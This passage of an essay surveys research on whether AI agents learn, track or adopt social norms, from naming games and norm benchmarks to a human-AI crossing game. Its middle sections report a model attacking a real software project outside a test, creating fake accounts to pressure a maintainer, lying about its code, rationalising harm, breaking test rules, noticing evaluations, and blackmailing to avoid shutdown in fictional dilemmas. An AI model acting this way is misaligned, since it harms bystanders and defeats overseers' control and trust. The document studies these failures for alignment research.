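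The cause was how the model used its memory. After two failed rounds, in which an agent played M and met Q, then played Q and met M, it chose M 85% of the time. With the letters swapped, an unbiased agent would choose Q just as often, but this one did so only 45% of the time. Testing one model with an empty memory would not reveal this bias. Ashery and colleagues conclude that developers need to test for bias in groups as well as in single models.

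They also tested how firmly the groups held to their letter by adding agents that always played a different one. In theoretical models, the minority needed to overturn a convention had ranged from 10% to 40%, and in an experiment with people it was about 25%. Among the language models it ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter the group had started with. The lowest figure came from a group of 48, where 2% is a single agent. In another model, groups that had agreed on the weaker letter dropped it without any outside pressure. All four models are old by the standards of 2026, so the exact figures may not apply to newer ones, but the range is still a reason not to assume that a group of artificial agents will be as hard to sway as a group of people.

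Ashery and colleagues take the results to show that AI systems can develop social conventions without being programmed to. Barrie and Törnberg (2025) disagree in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*. They suggest that a language model may recognise the naming game, a classic of the research literature, and reproduce the outcome described in its training data. In their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli grant that contaminated training data can spoil some experiments of this kind, but deny that it rules out the study of emergent behaviour in groups.

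The results support the reply. According to the published theory, every letter should be equally likely to win, so models that were copying published results should not have favoured M. Their tipping points should not have varied so much from model to model either. The models' agreement is less impressive, because the simple rule-following agents of the original naming game also reach it, at much the same pace. An agent can keep a letter that works and drop one that doesn't without understanding conventions.

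This game has the same structure as Lewis's driving problem, but with ten options instead of two. Both players get the same payoff, so neither has a temptation to cheat that a norm would need to restrain. The game penalizes both players for a mismatch, and neither can reproach the other. The experiments with minorities show that the agents respond when the pattern around them changes, so they are sensitive to the convention and have not merely settled into the same habit. But none of this is evidence about whether they could treat a letter as the one that others ought to use.

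Similar patterns arise in much simpler creatures. *Normative Expectations in Human and Nonhuman Animals* describes female fruit flies that watch other females choose males of a certain colour and then choose such males themselves. The preference spreads until it becomes a local tradition. The article uses the flies to question Heyes on whether conformity learned from others is enough for normativity, or whether normativity also requires enforcement, or even comment on what is appropriate. Someone who says that the language models have a norm of naming M should be ready to say that the flies have a norm of choosing males of that colour.

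Other experiments with language models have come closer to enforcement. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports work by Horiguchi and colleagues in which agents with different degrees of boldness and vengefulness formed metanorms just by talking to one another. A metanorm is a norm about enforcing norms, for instance that one should disapprove of people who let queue-jumpers get away with it. Agents that arrive at such a rule are judging conduct as well as matching it. But the worry about training data is more serious here than in the naming game, because the text a model is trained on includes plenty of people talking in just this way. The survey also describes Evolutionary Agent, a system whose designers set the starting norms and the direction in which they should develop. Agents that conform better are more likely to reproduce, so an obedient population is evidence of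 the selection and shows very little about the agents themselves.

*Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) argues that researchers should look for the mechanisms behind such behaviour, and proposes testing for Bicchieri's two kinds of expectation. Its method is ablation, removing one part of a system to see what changes. For example, researchers could let agents see what others do but hide what others say they should do. If the agents' behaviour stayed the same, it did not depend on normative expectations and would be at most what Bicchieri calls a descriptive norm. The paper also criticises agents with built-in modules for handling norms, a description that fits EMIL-A. When such agents follow norms, we learn that the design works, but not much about how norms arise. The same criticism applies to the built-in motives of the berry agents and the apple collectors.

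### What someone like me would do

Joel Leibo and Raphael Köster, who both worked on the berry study, have since helped develop a theory in which following a norm doesn't require a reward. It first appeared in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024), whose stated theme is treating humans like AIs and AIs like humans. A revised version, *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026), focuses on people.

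The theory supposes that a person's brain contains something that works like a language model. It takes in the current situation along with any relevant memories and predicts what comes next. To decide what to do, a person in effect answers three questions:

1. What sort of situation am I in?
2. Who am I, and what is my role here?
3. How would someone like me normally act in these circumstances?

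The answer to the third question becomes the action. In one example, Alice sees an apple and a banana. She is hungry and remembers that she likes apples, so the most likely continuation is that she eats the apple. If she also remembers that her friend Bob asked her to save the apple for him, she will probably eat the banana. A memory that eating apples is forbidden would have a similar but stronger effect, and she would recall it whenever she saw an apple. Alice never calculates which fruit would satisfy her most. Leibo and colleagues accept that people sometimes weigh options this way, but regard it as another behavior people learn in certain settings, such as economics departments.

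This theory takes from the philosopher Ruth Millikan the idea that conventions are patterns people reproduce because of the weight of precedent. One can test whether an agent is sensitive to a convention by replacing some of its memories of people standing in line with memories of people taking tickets. The agent is sensitive to the convention if it becomes more likely to take a ticket the more of these memories one replaces.

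A sanction is information from other people that makes an action less likely. It can also influence people it wasn't aimed at. If you tell a friend that the prime minister behaved disgracefully, the prime minister won't hear it, but your friend learns what people expect of prime ministers. The berry agents, by contrast, could learn from punishment only through its effect on their own scores. A behaviour is normative when strangers share a convention of sanctioning people to encourage it, so a norm is a convention about approval and disapproval.

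The theory also separates explicit norms, which people can put into words, from implicit ones, such as how near to stand to someone. A new explicit norm is like an instruction in a language model's prompt, and it affects behaviour only when the person recalls it. Enough repetition changes the person, much as training changes the model itself, so that they follow the norm without thinking about it. Leibo and colleagues say that people usually follow the implicit norm when the two conflict, and note that training shapes a language model's behaviour more reliably than prompting does.

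They set out to explain five features of human norms:

| Feature | Explanation |
|---|---|
| Norms depend on context | The situation and the person's role are part of what the prediction starts from |
| Their content is often arbitrary | Any pattern with enough precedents can sustain itself |
| People follow them automatically | A familiar situation needs only a short prediction |
| They can change fast | Each person who switches adds a precedent for the next |
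| Sanctions support them | A norm is by definition a pattern of sanctioning |

The first and third explanations seem the most informative because they connect facts about people to a mechanism that researchers can build and study. The last is true by definition, as Leibo and colleagues more or less say. Lewis and later game theorists had already explained why conventions can be arbitrary and why they can change suddenly.

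Leibo and colleagues claim that their theory is nonetheless better because it is simpler. Theories based on rational choice need a mechanism for maximising something and a list of what each person wants, while theirs needs only prediction. But it makes a large assumption, that the predictor has already absorbed the language and habits of an entire culture. The theory starts with people who know how to behave and, as Leibo and colleagues acknowledge, explains less about where that knowledge came from. It is therefore unclear which approach is simpler. According to the 2024 paper, a theory can be judged only by its usefulness, and it is still early to tell which is better by that standard.

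Two claims that matter for artificial agents are explicitly conjectures. The first is that populations with established norms will tend to keep them, because sanctions encourage compliance and set precedents for more sanctions. The second is that newcomers will adopt these norms by watching whom the others sanction. Evidence from the other simulations is mixed. The apple collectors passed on their prohibitions but lost their obligations, and some groups of language models abandoned a letter they had all been using. Neither experiment included sanctions, so neither is a fair test of the conjectures. But they suggest that stability may depend on details the conjectures leave out, such as how many examples a newcomer sees and how the model handles its memory.

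Suppose the second conjecture is true, and a language model that joins the queue soon waits its turn and scolds those who don't. Leibo and colleagues would say it has adopted the norm. They would be right on the reading of Hart that treats accepting a rule as only a disposition. Their theory makes it hard to distinguish tracking a norm from adopting one, because it treats the agent's prediction of what someone like it would do as also being its decision to do it.

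A sceptic can answer that a prediction about people like me is still only a prediction. If everyone like me started to push in, the most likely continuation would be that I push in too. Bicchieri's norm followers might do the same, because their preference for waiting is conditional. But they want the others to wait and will be sorry to see the queue collapse, whereas the third question doesn't require the agent to want anything. *I Know I Should*, a symposium abstract by Leibo, Levine and colleagues, describes competence with norms as sensing what one should do and caring enough to do it, and says that whether current AI designs can achieve it is "still debated". Two of the symposium's speakers, John Michael and Luca Tummolini, propose a source for the caring. They argue that when people act together, each can see that the others are relying on them, and this creates a sense of commitment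 that keeps them going even when their interests diverge. The naming game did not test for this sense of commitment.

Leibo and colleagues (2024) think that machines should be sensitive to local standards of appropriateness, whether they adopt norms or only track them. In 2016, researchers worried that a cleaning robot might throw away a stray phone along with the sweet wrappers, because it is hard to specify everything people want from a cleaner. A robot based on a language model can instead play the role of a human janitor. When such systems fail, it is more often because they lose track of their role. Leibo and colleagues are wary of trying to give machines the correct values, since people disagree about values and one group may end up imposing its own on the rest. They hold that societies stay together because they have ways of settling conflicts, including a shared sense of what is appropriate.

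The same paper concedes that appropriateness can also keep bad behaviour in place. An agent that learned to comply from the women in Bicchieri's veil example might reproach one of them for a lapse, giving the next newcomer another precedent to learn from.

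## Whether language models act on the norms they know

Leibo and colleagues think people decide what to do by predicting what someone like them would do. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that language models don't decide this way. If they did, knowing a norm would be much the same as following it. But a model can correctly predict what most people approve of and still miss what a particular group expects. It can also identify an act as harmful to someone and still go ahead with it.

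### Predicting what people approve of

In January 2023, 555 Americans rated how appropriate it is to do certain things in certain situations, such as laughing at a job interview, crying on a bus or reading in church. Combining 37 behaviours with 15 situations gave 555 scenarios, and each person rated 50 of them from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, asked language models to estimate the average American rating for every scenario. They asked each model five times per scenario and averaged its answers.

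The researchers scored people and models by their average distance from the group's rating. Suppose a woman gives 8 to reading in church, 8 to reading in class and 6 to kissing at the cinema. The group's averages were 6.43, 7.89 and 4.57, so she is off by 1.57, 0.11 and 1.43, or 1.04 on average. GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from early 2025, was off by 3.05 on these three scenarios, which were among its worst. Over all 555 scenarios it was off by only 0.68, less than any of the 555 people. Because people could give only whole numbers, the researchers also rounded the models' answers.

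| Model | Average error | Average error, rounded | People it beat, rounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 99.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 0.85 | 98.7% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 96.0% |

The models had an advantage, since they estimated the average while people gave their own ratings. If half of a group rated singing in a bar 3 and the other half 7, the average would be 5 and everyone would be off by 2, even if they all knew how opinion was divided. A model that answered 5 would have no error. Strimling and colleagues reply that a rating of appropriateness is more a report of what someone thinks the shared standard is than a personal preference. That may be true of crying on a bus, but the women in Bicchieri's veil example would have to choose between reporting their own opinion and what they believed everyone else thought, and an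 average of their ratings could reflect either. So the ranking probably overstates how well the models did compared with people, although an error of less than one point on a ten-point scale is still small.

The models also tended to err in the same direction on the same scenarios, with correlations between 0.29 and 0.60. All four rated kissing at the cinema as more acceptable than people did, and mumbling there as less acceptable. Three rated reading in church far too low, while GPT-5 rated it somewhat too high. Strimling and colleagues speculate that people took reading in church to mean reading hymns and prayers, that films and novels make kissing at the cinema look more welcome than it is, and that mumbling is the politest way to talk during a film. Because the models share errors, a designer who checked one model's judgment of a norm against another's would often find them agreeing on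 the wrong answer.

All the raters were American. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) extends the question to 90 societies, using more than 25,000 people's ratings of 15 behaviours in 10 situations. Models make societies look more alike than they are. A café robot that relied on such a model might predict roughly how people feel about queue-jumping but underestimate how much those feelings differ between countries.

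### Picking up a norm that nobody states

Even perfect knowledge of a country's average opinion would not tell a newcomer how one group of friends behaves. *SCENE* (Jacniacki and Bilski, 2026) tests whether language models can work out a group's norms in a group chat. In one scenario, exam results have just come out, and the hidden norm is to respond to bad news with a dark joke instead of sympathy. The model being tested is the newcomer. A language model plays each of the three or four other members, who know the norm, follow it and react when the newcomer breaks it. The newcomer sees only the chat and some background about the setting and the people in it, and nobody tells it that there is a norm or a test. It can send a message, react to someone else's, or stay silent.

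Jacniacki and Bilski put each of six models through 1,000 chats of at most eight turns. One of their two measures of adaptation was how often a model backed down within three turns of a sanction, by apologising, retracting what it had said or changing its tone.

The second was whether the model learned from watching. For each chat in which it broke the norm at least once, they counted how often the others had demonstrated the norm before the first breach, and calculated what share of the model's actions after that breach also broke the norm. The correlation between the two numbers would be −1 if more demonstrations always went with a lower share of later breaches, and near 0 if demonstrations made no difference.

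| Model | Backed down after a sanction | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.3% | −0.334 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.7% | −0.243 |
| Gemma 3-27B | 71.9% | −0.045 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.7% | −0.035 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 62.3% | −0.020 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 57.6% | 0.007 |

Only the first two correlations differ reliably from zero. Models also missed some kinds of sanction more than others. They backed down 80.4% of the time when someone told them off directly, but 61.4% when the group mocked them through parody.

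Both measures have weaknesses. An apology counts as backing down even if the model then carries on as before, and assistants apologise readily. The correlation leaves out every chat in which the model never broke the norm. A model that always stopped after its first breach would show no correlation, even though it could not have learned faster. A Gemini model also did the scoring, which may have helped Gemini 3.1 Pro.

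In another part of the experiment, Jacniacki and Bilski paired norms that require opposite things, so that a model couldn't do well on both just by behaving as it always does. The models complied 99.3% of the time when the group used first names, but only 64.3% of the time when it used formal titles. They also did better with groups that wanted long answers than with groups that wanted short ones. Much of what looks like fitting in may therefore be a coincidence between the group's norms and the way assistants already talk.

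The same research group removed this luck in a second benchmark, *LoSoNA* (Winiarek, Bilski and Jacniacki, 2026). They wrote chats in which the participants follow a norm, such as answering a friend's bad news with a practical next step or a question about what went wrong. The model under test read the chat and wrote one reply. The researchers threw out any scenario in which a baseline model gave a suitable reply without seeing the others follow the norm. They kept 38 scenarios and sampled three replies to each. A model passed a scenario if at least two of its three replies followed the norm.

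Eight models passed a third of the scenarios on average with an ordinary prompt, and the best, Claude Fable 5, passed 47.4%. The researchers then added a hint that the chat might contain a repeated pattern or norm relevant to the latest message, without revealing what it was. With the hint, Fable 5 passed 81.6%. Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 36.8% to 84.2%, passing 18 of the 24 scenarios it had failed and still passing all the others. Claude Opus 4.8 passed seven scenarios it had failed before but failed three it had passed, GPT-5.5 hardly changed, and Mistral Medium 3.1 got worse. These figures are rough because there were only 38 scenarios, and a Gemini model was again the judge.

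The jump is large enough to be credible despite such doubts, and it can't come from new information about the group, because the chat was the same both times. The two best models could find the norm when they looked for it, but without the hint they often answered in their usual manner. They often failed to use an ability they had, even where following the norm required no sacrifice.

Norm sensitivity may be all we should want from an agent in a chat group. Jacniacki and Bilski warn that an agent which reads a group well is easier to mistake for a member and better placed to manipulate people, and that it may copy the group's cruelty along with its jokes. Tay, a far less skilled chatbot, copied cruelty from its users in 2016. A model that followed a group's manners but kept some norms of its own would be safer, provided those norms guided its actions.

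### Knowing that an act is harmful

Evidence on that point comes from a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI set Claude Mythos 5, a model made by Anthropic, to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network. The model had internet access, and its cybersecurity safeguards were off. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that, at worst, the model tried to get malicious code into a real software project unrelated to the test and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. Nobody was harmed. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model acted outside the scope of the test in ways that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs.

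The rule against harming bystanders is stricter than the norm of queueing, and Bicchieri would probably call it a moral norm because it holds whatever others do. The model had also encountered this rule in training. Semafor's *Anthropic, OpenAI models attempt to fool humans* points out that Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document on how the model should behave, tells it to "basically never directly lie or actively deceive". Yet Mythos 5 told people that its malicious code was an innocent mistake.

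During the incident, the model wrote in its reasoning that the people it was targeting were simulated. If it had honestly believed this, it would have broken no norm against harming people. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the episode in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* to find out whether the belief mattered. On long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and inserted up to 16 pieces of information stating or suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then either let the model continue, with a tool that made up the results of its actions so that nothing reached the internet, or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

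After about four additions, Mythos 5 wrote more often than not that attacking would harm a real person and was out of bounds. It still attacked in every run the researchers observed, even with all 16 additions. It stopped in most runs only when they also inserted a section with an instruction not to attack, and even then it attacked in 3 of 25.

So an order changed the model's conduct when the reasons for the order had not. Similarly, a customer who could explain all along why pushing in was unfair, but kept doing it until a sign told him to wait, would be tracking instructions. The model used the same edited summary to answer the questions, and the additions influenced its answers. This counts against the objection that it may have acted as it did because it relied on the older parts of the summary, which contradicted the additions and included a plan already under way.

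Six of the seven models in this experiment, including Mythos 5, often attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that doing so would harm real people. The exception was Claude Opus 5.5. The result depends partly on the wording of the question, since only three models showed a clear gap when asked just whether the maintainer was real.

Part of the explanation may be inattention. When models attacked, they wrote about possible harm to real people or systems in only 11% to 57% of runs, depending on the model. A direct question makes a model consider the harm, but a hard task seems to draw its attention away. People are like this too. A man running for a train may push past a queue without thinking, yet readily agree, if asked, that he shouldn't have.

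The rest looks less innocent. Järviniemi and colleagues list 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. For example, Mythos 5 inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although plenty of human programmers use such assistants. Every clearly invalid argument the researchers found favoured the conclusion that let the attack continue. Mythos 5 gave more of these arguments than weaker models from the same company, so lack of ability probably doesn't explain them. The researchers call this motivated reasoning and suspect that the motive is to finish the task.

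These bad arguments could be evidence that the model has the norm after all. People who jump a queue and feel no obligation to wait don't bother with excuses. If harming the maintainer had made no difference to Mythos 5, it would have had no need to conclude that he was simulated. This argument has some force, but a model trained on human text will have learned how people excuse themselves, and can produce an excuse without having the norm. In many runs, the model carried out the attack without mentioning harm. At most, the norm affected what the model wrote about the attack more than it affected the attack itself.

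### Newer models

Järviniemi and colleagues then ran eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity tasks, to see how often they would attack outsiders.

| Model | Runs that ended in an attempted attack | Main reason given when it held back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
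| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Neither GPT-5.5 nor Opus 5.5 tried to deliver an attack, but GPT-5.5 sometimes developed and tested one, which Opus 5.5 never did. They also gave different reasons for holding back. GPT-5.5's reasons resembled those of the planner in the café, and it might go further if the obstacles disappeared. Opus 5.5's sounded like the adopter's. Stated reasons are weak evidence, though, particularly since Mythos 5's reasoning proved unreliable.

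Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 did much better on these tasks. They were also much more likely to write that the task might be a test of their alignment (whether they reliably act as their developers intend), which Mythos 5 did in only 2% of runs. The later models may have better norms, or they may be better at noticing when they are being tested, and Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't tell which. In 89% of its runs, GPT-6 Astra correctly stated that the results of its actions were made up. Its attacks still went outside its instructions, but they might not carry over to a setting it took to be real.

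Models also differed in Anthropic's own replays. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs replayed from one point in the record, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models.

Models also don't always recognise their own rule-breaking when asked about it. *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, an article in The Decoder, describes another AISI study, in which five models broke the rules of cybersecurity tests in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs. When the researchers asked about it afterwards, the models called their conduct wrong in fewer than half of the cases and often described it as permitted. Unlike Mythos 5, these models often failed to recognise that the rule applied to what they had done.

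### Teaching the reasons

If models learn to give good answers and to behave well separately, developers might train them in a way that connects the two. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's search for such a method. The work began with a failure from 2025, when models from several companies sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for instance by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down.

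Kutasov and colleagues found that training a model on similar dilemmas with good endings improved its scores on the test the examples resembled, but not on separate audits of its behaviour. Including reasons in the examples worked better. Clauday's summary of the work, *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What*, gives figures for one test in which the model initially blackmailed in 22% of cases. Training on good responses alone reduced this to 15%, and training on the same responses with the ethical deliberation left in reduced it to 3%.

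In the most interesting experiment, researchers trained the model on conversations in which a person faces a difficult ethical choice and the model gives advice. Although the model faced no dilemmas of its own in this training, its misconduct on one test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. According to Clauday, this training set of 3 million tokens (words or parts of words) worked as well as 85 million tokens of examples modelled on the test. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories of AI systems behaving well also helped.

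In these experiments, learning to judge other people's choices changed how the model made its own. Hart thought that people who accept a rule apply the same standard to themselves and to others, so this change is closer to adoption than anything the berry agents or apple collectors did. The result also seems to contradict the replays, where Mythos 5 judged the attack correctly and carried it out. But the fictional dilemmas presented the model with an ethical choice, whereas Mythos 5 was deep in a long technical task that kept failing. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training may carry over less well to such tasks than to direct questions, though they lacked the details of Anthropic's training needed to settle the question. Kutasov and colleagues also worked with older Claude models, so their results don't show how much this kind of training would affect the newest ones.

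Developers are nevertheless relying more on reasons and less on rules. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) explains the reasons for what the company asks of the model, whereas the previous version was mostly a list of principles. The Decoder's *Anthropic rewrites Claude's rulebook to explain why values matter* reports the company's worry that a model trained on a rule such as always recommending professional help when a conversation turns emotional might learn to see itself as protecting itself instead of helping people. Anthropic keeps strict rules only for a few absolute prohibitions, and for now it ranks human oversight above the model's own ethical views, because those views could be mistaken.

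OpenAI moved in the same direction in October 2026, when it revised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. The new version keeps firm limits and treats instructions as usually the clearest sign of what people value, but models are expected to use judgment in situations that no instruction covers. OpenAI's reason is that more capable models will meet more such situations. Arnold and Scheutz had made a similar argument about robots.

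The replays raise a problem for this policy. Mythos 5 had no instruction to leave that maintainer alone, so it had to rely on its judgment, and it concluded that he was simulated. An explicit prohibition worked far better, but the researchers knew what to prohibit only because the attack had already happened. Teaching a model reasons may be the only way to cover cases that nobody foresees, but a model that learns to reason about norms may also learn to find arguments for not following them.

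### What would show that a model had adopted a norm

A disposition to behave well could count as adopting a norm even if it comes entirely from training. Children's norms also come from training, and on one reading of Hart a well-trained model could qualify. It then matters how far the disposition extends. In the café example, we could test whether the customer waits when nobody is looking, when the custom takes an unfamiliar form, and when waiting puts her at a disadvantage.

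The first is becoming hard to carry out on language models, because any test is a form of observation and the newer models often notice it. Mythos 5's 60% is therefore more informative than the near-zero rates of its successors, since Mythos 5 rarely wrote that anyone might be testing its alignment. Researchers could compare runs in which a model voices such a suspicion with runs in which it doesn't, but a model can suspect something without writing it down. Records of ordinary use would be better evidence, though any harm in them would be real. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators take bad conduct in a simulation seriously even if the model says it knows it is in one. That seems right, since the model that targeted a real maintainer had also said he was simulated.

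New settings are easier to arrange, and the results so far are mixed. The advice experiment is one success. Mythos 5.1 attacked in only 0.3% of runs on the 100 tasks, but it often attacked in replays of the original incident, where the attack was already under way. A norm that guides a person only at the start of a task is still useful, but few people would say she had adopted it.

The experiments differ most in what a model had to give up to follow the norm. In the group chats, a model gave up nothing by using formal titles. In AISI's tasks, leaving outsiders alone could mean failing the assigned task, and the model's training rewards success. Researchers could vary this tradeoff by making the honest route to the data easier or harder and the attack more or less convenient. If GPT-5.5 held back only because of obstacles, it should attack more often as they are removed, while a model guided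 by the norm should attack no more often than before. Even people's behavior would change somewhat, so the test should be how much temptation it takes for the model to break the norm, compared with a conscientious person in the same job.

None of these experiments tested whether models hold one another to a norm while they work. Such a test would need a task with two agents, in which one proposes attacking an outsider and researchers watch how the other responds. A model that went along with the plan, and condemned it only when asked afterwards, would know the norm as Hart's observer does. If the model objected unprompted, and kept objecting when the task was about to fail, the case for adoption would be much stronger. Someone who thinks adoption requires caring could still ask whether anything mattered to the model.

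## Agents that must coordinate with people

Whether a self-driving car should drive partly onto the pavement to let an ambulance pass on a narrow street depends on local custom, which differs between Lisbon and San Francisco. Symons and Abumusab say that people in each city act on common knowledge of what to do. The driver moves over because she expects pedestrians to make room, and they make room because they expect her to move over. A car programmed only with the traffic laws would have neither expectation. Symons and Abumusab thought Tesla's autopilot had little or no social agency because it didn't adapt readily to such local habits.

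A self-driving car has only a few seconds to respond correctly, and pedestrians will not care whether it believes that drivers ought to make way. Traffic is therefore a good place to find out how much an agent can achieve by being sensitive to norms without adopting them.

### The crossing game

*Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reduces such encounters to a computer game. Two players, one a pedestrian and the other a car, approach a crossing at right angles. They can only speed up or slow down, and a game lasts about six seconds. Each player starts with 50 points and loses points whenever it changes speed. Whoever crosses first gains 50 more. A collision leaves the car with −100 points and the pedestrian with −150.

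Drivers choosing a side of the road don't mind which side it is, but here both players want to go first. Suppose changing speed loses no points and a player who gives way always ends up with 50. If *q* is the chance that the other player gives way, pressing on earns the car an average of 100*q* − 100(1 − *q*) points, which is more than 50 when *q* is above 0.75. Pressing on earns the pedestrian an average of 100*q* − 150(1 − *q*), which is more than 50 only when *q* is above 0.8. The car therefore has slightly more reason to press on, but each player still has to guess what the other will do.

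The researchers recorded 3,456 games between 96 people, sorted them by the pair's combined score, and looked for what distinguished the good games from the bad. They describe three principles:

1. Outcome predictability: in good games, it soon becomes clear who will go first. The researchers trained a network to estimate, from the last second of movement, the chances that the pedestrian goes first, that the car does, or that they collide. They then calculated the entropy of these chances. Three equal chances give 1.58 bits, while chances of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02 give 0.54. Entropy fell quickly in the best games and stayed high until late in those that ended in a collision.
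2. Value alignment: one player claims priority and the other concedes it. From the players' speeds and the distances they have covered, the researchers calculated an angle for each, from 0° for pure self-interest to 90° for pure altruism. In good games the two angles soon add up to about 90°. The sum is lower when both players race for the crossing and higher when both hold back.
3. Advantage awareness: the player who starts nearer or faster tends to go first. From an even start it is more often the car, which fits its smaller penalty.

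Yang and colleagues call these principles social norms. But the players had no way to reproach each other, so the principles are closer to a convention about right of way. They also describe only movement, so a player who slowed down because she was distracted would get the same angle as one who slowed down out of kindness.

The researchers then wrote the principles into instructions for five small, fast language models. Even these models answer too slowly for a six-second game, so the first test used recordings. At 6,924 moments in the human games, a model took over one player for two seconds and chose a speed every half second, while the other player moved as recorded. Given only a description of the task, four of the five models had a higher collision risk than people. Telling them to infer the other player's intentions helped little, and telling them to put safety first made them too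 cautious. Given the three principles, three of the models had a lower collision risk than people and still went first about as often as people did.

For live games, the researchers trained small networks to imitate one of the models, with one network for each set of instructions. Twenty-four new people each played 72 games against these networks. The table compares the version with the three principles to the others and to the earlier human pairs.

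| Compared with | Combined score | Agent's own score |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the task only | Nearly 4 times as high | About 2.5 times as high |
| Instruction to infer intentions | 51% higher | 9% higher |
| Human pairs | 43% higher | 24% higher |
| Instruction to put safety first | 12% higher | 11% higher |

An agent that simply tried not to crash could get most of the fourfold gain over the plain description. The pair loses 250 points in a collision and earns at most 150 from a crossing, so a version that crashes now and then will have a very low average. The principles added 12% to what avoiding crashes achieved. People also did best against the version with the principles, scoring 68 points on average.

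The researchers also trained four more networks to copy people directly from the human games, then had all eight play one another. None of the four did as well as the version with the principles. The one trained only on the best games did worse than the three trained on a wider range, probably because its training games included no recoveries from a bad start. Advantage awareness mattered most when an agent met a copy of itself. Two identical agents tend to make the same choice, so they need some difference between their situations to settle who goes first. This could become important if many cars on a street run the same software.

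The finished network would hardly count as having adopted a norm, since it only takes in ten numbers, such as positions and speeds, and returns a speed. Yet it coordinated with strangers better than strangers had with one another. It isn't a full example of norm sensitivity either, because the researchers rather than the network detected the pattern, and the network can't update it. On a street where pedestrians always went first, someone would have to collect data from new games and retrain it.

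Yang and colleagues also say that their agents moved beyond pursuing their own advantage towards socially normative behaviour. The experiment doesn't establish this. The agents that followed the principles also scored more points, so they never had to choose between the norm and their own score.

### What people expect of a machine

The people in the live games did not know that every opponent was a program, and they might have held their opponents to different norms if they had known. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (Niszczota and Antoniou, 2026) tested this with two standard games about dividing money.

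In the dictator game, one player decides how to split £10 with another, who has no say. A sample of 1,153 people in the UK rated each of the 11 whole-pound splits from very inappropriate (−1) to very appropriate (1). Half read that a person had chosen the split, and half that a person had left the choice to a language model. As in Kimbrough and Vostroknutov's work, a bonus for matching the most common answer gave participants a reason to report what they thought others approved of.

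In the ultimatum game, the second player can reject the offer, in which case neither player gets anything. Here 1,505 people in the United States rated how appropriate it would be to reject each offer. The table gives some of the differences between their ratings for offers from a model and for offers from a person.

| Share offered, out of 10 | Making this split (dictator game) | Rejecting this offer (ultimatum game) |
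|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.10 | −0.09 |
| 2 | −0.17 | −0.04 |
| 4 | −0.21 | +0.08 |
| 5 | −0.20 | +0.06 |
| 6 | −0.12 | +0.12 |
| 8 | −0.06 | +0.15 |
| 10 | +0.07 | +0.17 |

Participants rated an equal split as the most appropriate choice for both people and models. But they rated the eight of 11 splits that gave the recipient £7 or less as reliably less appropriate when they came from a model. In the ultimatum game, they rated rejection as reliably more appropriate when a model had made the offer, but only for offers of 6 or more. Niszczota and Antoniou suggest that people have a norm that models should not give too little when the recipient cannot refuse, or give away too much of the money of the person they act for.

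The differences are small, at most about a third of a point on the four-point scale. It is also unclear whether they have to do with machines, because the model was acting for someone else, while the person it was compared with was acting for himself. People might equally object to a lawyer who gave away a client's money. Separating the effect of being a machine from the effect of acting for someone else would require a third group, in which the person left the choice to another human.

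The researchers also tested the reverse case, in which a model rejects a person's offer. They had expected people to find this less appropriate than a rejection by a human, but found no reliable difference overall. People seem willing to let a machine reject an unfair offer on someone's behalf, which is a mild form of enforcement. Their behavior might still differ from their answers. In another experiment that Niszczota and Antoniou discuss, people playing for themselves rejected high offers less often when the offers came from an AI.

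### Tutors, assistants and friends

What people expect of a machine also depends on its job. In *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025) imagine a user who tells a chatbot that he is lonely and depressed and has nobody to talk to. The chatbot answers that it can't discuss his personal life and that he should look for help elsewhere. This would look like a serious fault in an app that screens people for mental health problems, but from a maths tutor it could be a sensible limit, and the user might feel embarrassed for having said too much.

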